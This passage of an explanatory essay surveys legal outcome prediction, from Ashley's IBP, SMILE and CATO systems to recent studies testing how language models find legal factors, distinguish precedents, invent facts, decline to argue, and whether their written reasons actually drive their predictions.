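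Another argument for prediction without reasons is that judges may not decide cases for legal reasons. Chen (2018), in *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, argues that statistical analysis can detect non-legal influences on judges and so help to remove bias. If a judge rules for a defendant out of prejudice, a program that predicts the result by citing precedents is wrong about the judge's reasons, even though it accurately explains its own prediction.

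This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know why judges really decide as they do. It matters less to a lawyer writing a brief, who has to give the judge legal reasons anyway. Benjamin Alarie, a law professor and chief executive of Blue J Legal, a company that sells predictions, would also leave judges out of predictions. He argues that the law should work the same way for everybody regardless of the judge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Keep Judges and Lawyers Out of Legal Predictions, Tech CEO Says*. But a program that ignores judges cannot show whether they treat people differently, which Chen wants to find out.

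### Objections that better explanations would not answer

Other researchers criticize statistical prediction for reasons that are easy to confuse with Ashley's. Medvedeva is concerned that many programs do not really forecast anything. The European Court of Human Rights writes the facts section of a judgment after reaching a decision, and its description of the facts may reflect that decision. When Medvedeva and colleagues instead used summaries that the court sends to governments before the hearing, accuracy fell by around 10 percent. In mid-2022 their website, which tracks predictions of new judgments, reported an accuracy of 58.3 percent for the previous year.

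Researchers can fix this problem with the input, as Lera and colleagues did by using only earlier filings, but their program still could not give a lawyer a legal argument. Raina and colleagues used facts from the judgments, so even their modest scores may overstate accuracy in real forecasting.

Bench-Capon objects that machine learning relies on past decisions. A court with a hard case may create a new rule or reinterpret old decisions, so the rule that best fits past cases may not be the one it applies. Medvedeva's experiments support this, since models trained on older cases did worse on newer ones. Even a perfect explanation of the prediction would not help if the law had changed. Ashley's programs partly share this problem because they also rely on past decisions, but an expert can revise a domain model without waiting for hundreds of new cases.

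Bex and Prakken argue that if a program is right about 80 percent of its test cases, it does not follow that a judge can give its prediction in the case at hand an 80 percent probability of being right. Suppose 80 percent of people with an Italian first name are Italian. If all we know about a man is that he is called Giovanni, we can reasonably say there is an 80 percent chance that he is Italian. If we learn that his surname is Dutch, we no longer can. Similarly, the judge knows much more about the case than the predicted outcome.

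This applies to IBP's 91 percent accuracy as much as to any neural network's score. Bex and Prakken accept that a gambler with no other information could sensibly bet on the prediction, but they think only the content of the explanation could be useful to a judge. Programs built on models of legal reasoning can provide an explanation, but high accuracy does not prove that the explanation is legally acceptable. Bex and Prakken therefore want legal experts to rate the explanations.

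## Whether language models can supply the legal reasons

Argument-based prediction needs factors, but cases are written as text, and IBP and VJAP relied on people to identify the factors in them. Ashley began trying to automate this step before today's large language models existed. These models learn from huge quantities of text and can write answers in ordinary prose.

### Finding factors in a text

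Ashley and Brüninghaus (2009), in *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes*, connected SMILE to IBP. The combined program read a short description of the facts, assigned factors, predicted the outcome and explained the prediction.

SMILE learned from case summaries in which people had marked the factors. The summaries were much like the ones first-year law students write. Ashley and Brüninghaus tried three ways of representing the text. The simplest treated a summary as an unordered collection of words. The other two added knowledge, for example by replacing the names of companies and people with their roles, so that the program could apply what it learned from a sentence about USM to other plaintiffs. These two did better, but SMILE still recognized factors rather poorly.

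In a 2022 commentary, Henry Prakken reports that IBP's predictive accuracy fell from 92 percent when people coded the factors to 64 percent when SMILE supplied them. IBP's domain model had scored 73 percent without any precedents when people supplied the factors.

A single missed factor can reverse the result on an issue. If SMILE had overlooked the public disclosure in *Dynamics*, IBP would have decided the secrecy issue for the plaintiff, and its explanation would still have looked sensible.

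Ashley and Brüninghaus believed that no earlier program could reason automatically about legal case texts, and Prakken agrees. He is less sure of their program's practical value, because nobody had tested whether lawyers could understand its explanations or would find them useful. The same was true of VJAP. He also points out that IBP uses majorities of precedents and the predictive strength of factors to reason about what a court will probably decide. An advocate can't simply repeat that reasoning to a judge, who wants to know what the court should decide.

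Ashley returned to the problem with Morgan Gray, Jaromir Savelka and Wesley Oliver, using cases about police car stops. The US Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and courts must decide whether a stop complied with it. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* summarizes the work. In 2023 the group used a program to identify factors, compared the sentences it found with experts' annotations, and showed that the factors helped predict outcomes. They also used machine learning to explain the outcomes in terms legal professionals could understand. In a 2024 study they used generative AI to find the factors.

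An ordinary classifier needs labeled examples of every factor on a fixed list. A generative model can instead use a written definition of a factor to classify the facts of a case. An expert could then add a factor by writing a sentence or two instead of labeling examples, although someone would still have to check the model's answers.

### What experts would still contribute

In the position paper *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*, Ashley, Santosh T.Y.S.S., Katie Atkinson and Matthias Grabmair consider whether more data is enough. They argue that researchers must combine legal expertise with models that learn from data.

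Ashley and his co-authors challenge the assumption that a model must absorb more legal knowledge as it gets better at predicting outcomes, and that researchers can later extract this knowledge as explanations. They find that this promise "has not been fulfilled", citing several studies in which the passages that influenced a model's predictions matched experts' choices only moderately well. Some of the findings they cite also make disagreement with an expert weaker evidence against a model than it may seem. In one study, two legal experts often disagreed about which words in a human rights case were important. In another, people predicted judgments about as well as random guessing, and knowing the law did not help them.

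In the position paper, Ashley and his co-authors are more optimistic about building domain models. Language models could help draft the lists of issues and factors that experts once took so long to write, but it was still unclear whether they could turn a large body of legal sources into a correct and well-organized model. The co-authors also note that a program can now write argumentative text easily, but that assessing competing arguments strategically is still hard. They want programs that show the arguments and help a lawyer work through them to a justified decision.

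Ashley went further in the abstract of *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation* (2026), where he calls knowledge-based models "passé" because machine learning and generative AI have replaced them. He thinks argument schemes, templates for typical legal arguments, may still be useful. A researcher can put the template for citing or distinguishing a precedent in a prompt and ask a language model to fill in the factors. Ashley also suggests that generative AI can identify the magnitude of a factor, which would recover some of the detail CATO lost when it replaced HYPO's scales.

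Ashley no longer expects experts to build the whole system by hand, but he still wants arguments in the form HYPO used. His group has run several experiments to test whether language models can produce such arguments reliably.

### Comparing two cases

Ashley co-authored *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026), which divides one part of legal argument, distinguishing a precedent, into three tasks. The researchers gave the models lists of factors, not the text of any case.

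In one of their examples, the plaintiff took no security measures and signed an agreement waiving confidentiality, but the defendant knew that the information was confidential. The plaintiff in the precedent also took no security measures, and lost.

Task 1 is to identify every distinction, meaning a difference that makes the precedent a poor analogy. The defendant's knowledge is a distinction because it helps the new plaintiff and was absent from the earlier case, which the plaintiff lost. The waiver is not a distinction because it only weakens the new plaintiff's position, and the earlier plaintiff lost even without one.

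In **Task 2**, the model must decide whether a lawyer could emphasize a given distinction and whether the opponent could downplay it. This requires CATO's hierarchy, which links factors to broader legal concerns and those concerns to issues. The new plaintiff can emphasize the defendant's knowledge because nothing in the precedent suggested that the earlier defendant had notice of confidentiality. If another fact had given that defendant notice, the opponent could reply that the two cases were not so different. Some links in the hierarchy are weak, and an opposing factor with a strong link can cancel their support.

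In Task 3, the model must list all the significant distinctions, meaning those that a lawyer can emphasize and the opponent cannot downplay. It has to do the whole analysis by itself and gets credit only if its list is exactly right.

The researchers generated 253 problems for each task, with four factors per case, and used a conventional program to calculate the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of problems each model got right.

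| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 86 | 22 |
| Qwen3, with extended reasoning | 100 | 79 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 65 | 11 |
| Qwen3, without extended reasoning | 100 | 30 | 0 |

The strict scoring of Task 3 explains some of the drop. Suppose a problem has four distinctions, as one published example does, and a model judges each correctly 79 percent of the time. It would get all four right in about 38 percent of problems, close to Qwen3's score of 34 percent. But the same calculation for GPT-5 gives about 72 percent, far above its actual score of 23 percent. GPT-5 could usually analyze a distinction when someone pointed it out, but did much worse when it had to organize the whole comparison.

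The published reasoning of gpt-oss-120b contains a typical error. The model classified the defendant's identical product as a significant distinction on the grounds that nothing in the precedent supported the same issue. It missed the earlier defendant's invasive techniques, which did support that issue.

The study's title refers to its finding that models tended to write more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. On Task 2, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens, or fragments of text, when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern consistent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used about the same number of tokens either way on Task 2, and more for its correct answers on Task 3.

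This does not mean that longer reasoning causes mistakes, because hard problems probably take more work and also produce more errors, for models as for people. Extended reasoning seems to help a great deal, since the version of Qwen3 that used it scored 79 percent on Task 2, compared with 30 percent for the other version. The model that reasoned longest also did best on Task 3.

All of these models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. The conventional program that marked the answers in the study could apply the rules without error because someone had already supplied the factors and the hierarchy. A developer who has both might avoid the problem by having that program compare the cases and using a language model only for reading and writing.

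### Writing the three-step argument

Zhang, Gray, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, asked eight models to write complete arguments in HYPO's three steps. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, four versions of Meta's Llama, a Llama model that DeepSeek had adapted for reasoning, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Each problem consisted of a new case and two precedents, again as lists of factors. Another model, GPT-4.1, then listed the factors that each argument attributed to each case.

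The researchers measured invented factors as follows:

accuracy = 1 − (factors wrongly attributed to a case / factors actually in the three cases)

In the standard test, all eight models scored above 90 percent, and four of them scored about 96 or 97. The three cases in each argument had about 12 factors each, or about 36 in total, so a score of 97 percent means roughly one false statement of fact per argument, which opposing counsel could exploit. GPT-4o scored 99.6 percent, or about one false factor in every eight arguments.

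The models also left out many of the available factors. In the standard test, GPT-4o mentioned 85 percent of them and GPT-4o-mini only 42 percent. This measure is harder to interpret, because a good advocate may leave out a weak point on purpose. But some omissions were clearly mistakes. One Llama model was supposed to find similarities between the new case and the plaintiff's precedent, but failed to mention that in both, a former employee had brought development information to the defendant.

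In the hardest test, the new case had no factors in common with either precedent, and the models were instructed to stop if they found none. GPT-4o stopped in 26 of 30 problems, QwQ-32B in 17, and one Llama model in 15. Three of the eight models never stopped and instead argued from the irrelevant precedents. HYPO could not have made this mistake, because it selected precedents by the dimensions they shared with the new case.

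DeepSeek's model sometimes stated a rule correctly but did not follow it. In its preliminary reasoning, it wrote that it should stop if the new case and the precedent had no common factors. It then wrongly claimed that security measures and the defendant's knowledge were present in both cases, and based an argument on them.

Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, tried to prevent such failures by adding a review. One model wrote the argument, a "factor analyst" compared it with the lists of factors, and an "argument polisher" suggested improvements. The factor analyst could stop the system. All three roles used language models, and each step could be revised at most once.

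The review helped, but unevenly. When the cases had no common factors, one Llama model stopped 88 percent of the time with the review and 6 percent without it. GPT-4o stopped only 13 percent of the time even with the review. The system did better when a precedent had been won by the wrong side, stopping in 73 to 92 percent of those problems, depending on the model. The review also reduced invented factors when there was no basis for an argument, raising GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on this measure from 78 to 92 percent.

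Without the review, GPT-4o never stopped when there were no common factors, but it did so in 87 percent of the problems in the other study. The two experiments used different instructions and different numbers of factors per case, so neither figure is a stable measure of GPT-4o's ability. A lawyer would have to test the exact system in use.

Some of this can be fixed without a better language model, since one line of ordinary code can check whether two lists share an item. All the models in the later study of distinctions made perfect comparisons in Task 1, so newer models may well do better here, although that study did not test whether they would decline to argue. Every experiment started from factors, so none shows how the errors that hurt SMILE would affect these programs.

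### Looking for factors inside a model

*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, October 2026) examines whether the 26 factors from CATO correspond to anything in a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes a text. The study covers three small models whose internal workings are open to inspection: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B.

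They used AI to generate 6,992 passages that each expressed a chosen factor, plus 901 that expressed none. The passages were two to four sentences long. One described a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls, which expresses the factor for taking no security measures. A second AI model labeled the passages, and a third settled disagreements. A person who checked 220 of the passages without seeing the labels agreed with the labels on 217.

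Zhang and Ashley then trained a separate, simple classifier, called a probe, to detect each factor from the activations. They scored each probe by the probability that it would rank a random passage with the factor above a random passage without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored at least 0.998 for every factor in every model.

They also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. A single well-chosen feature scored about 0.95 on average and five scored about 0.99, while five random features scored between 0.53 and 0.58. The information about a factor was therefore fairly concentrated, so an expert could examine a handful of features instead of the whole network.

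But a program that used only words and pairs of adjacent words also achieved nearly perfect scores, which seriously limits what we can learn from the probes. Three of the four published examples for the missing security measures contain the same phrase about a shared drive with no access controls. A probe could succeed by detecting that kind of wording, even if the model had no general concept of inadequate security. Zhang and Ashley propose harder tests that keep the wording similar but change the legal facts, such as a passage where someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures.

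Some features also failed to separate facts that the law treats differently. In the smallest model, the same feature best predicted both that a competitor *could* reverse-engineer a product and that the defendant *had* done so. A defendant who could have taken the product apart but bribed an employee instead is in a very different legal position from one who did take it apart.

Even a probe that passed the harder tests would not show that the model uses a factor to reach a decision. A court reporter's transcript may contain every fact that decided a trial, and an expert could mark all the factors in it, but the transcript did not decide the trial. A model's activations likewise have to carry much information about the text, and a probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's answer. The models in this study did not predict any outcomes, so there was no decision for the factors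 to influence.

To find out, researchers would have to intervene in the model, for example by suppressing the feature for security measures while the model reads a case and seeing whether its prediction moves toward the defendant. They would also need to check that suppressing an unrelated feature does not have the same effect. Zhang and Ashley suggest such experiments as future work.

### When the argument is not the cause

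A language model can also write out its reasons, but it can write good reasons for either side. In the three-step experiments, the same model argued from the same facts for the plaintiff, then the defendant, then the plaintiff again. If it also predicts that the plaintiff will win and adds a persuasive argument, we can't tell from the argument's quality whether it influenced the prediction. The model might have based its prediction on the type of case or a familiar phrase, and written the argument because the user asked for one.

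In IBP the connection is easy to check. If someone removes the four precedents that decided the secrecy issue in *Dynamics*, IBP has to broaden its search or abstain on that issue. Researchers can test a language model similarly by changing a fact or legal authority it cites and checking whether the answer changes. This test is useful because a citation can be real and relevant without having affected the answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of this kind using human rights, US Supreme Court and contract data, cautions against treating a model's legal citations as sufficient evidence that its reasoning is faithful.

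Another approach is to have the language model translate a problem into formal logic and let a conventional program derive the answer, so that the derivation actually produces the result. *Know Your Limits* compares this approach with others on contract questions, using five language models. It reports that many legally sound conclusions follow formally only if someone adds assumptions that the text leaves unstated. Lawyers routinely supply such assumptions, often without noticing, and a language model that fills them in could get them wrong.

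An advocate can check an argument and use it in a brief, whatever caused the model to write it. But a client deciding whether to settle needs to know what the forecast was actually based on. If the model gives a 30 percent chance of winning and gives the missing security measures as the reason, the client may look for evidence of better security. Finding it will not raise the predicted chance if the forecast was based on something else.

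The hybrid programs that Ashley favors could avoid part of this problem. If a language model only identifies the factors, and a program like IBP predicts from them, the factors and precedents in the explanation are the ones that produced the prediction. The language model's choice of factors would still be hard to explain, like SCALE's labels, but a lawyer could contest it. In the dog-bite case, the guest's lawyer could point to the bowl of water and the treat and argue that the model wrongly classified JC's care as minimal.
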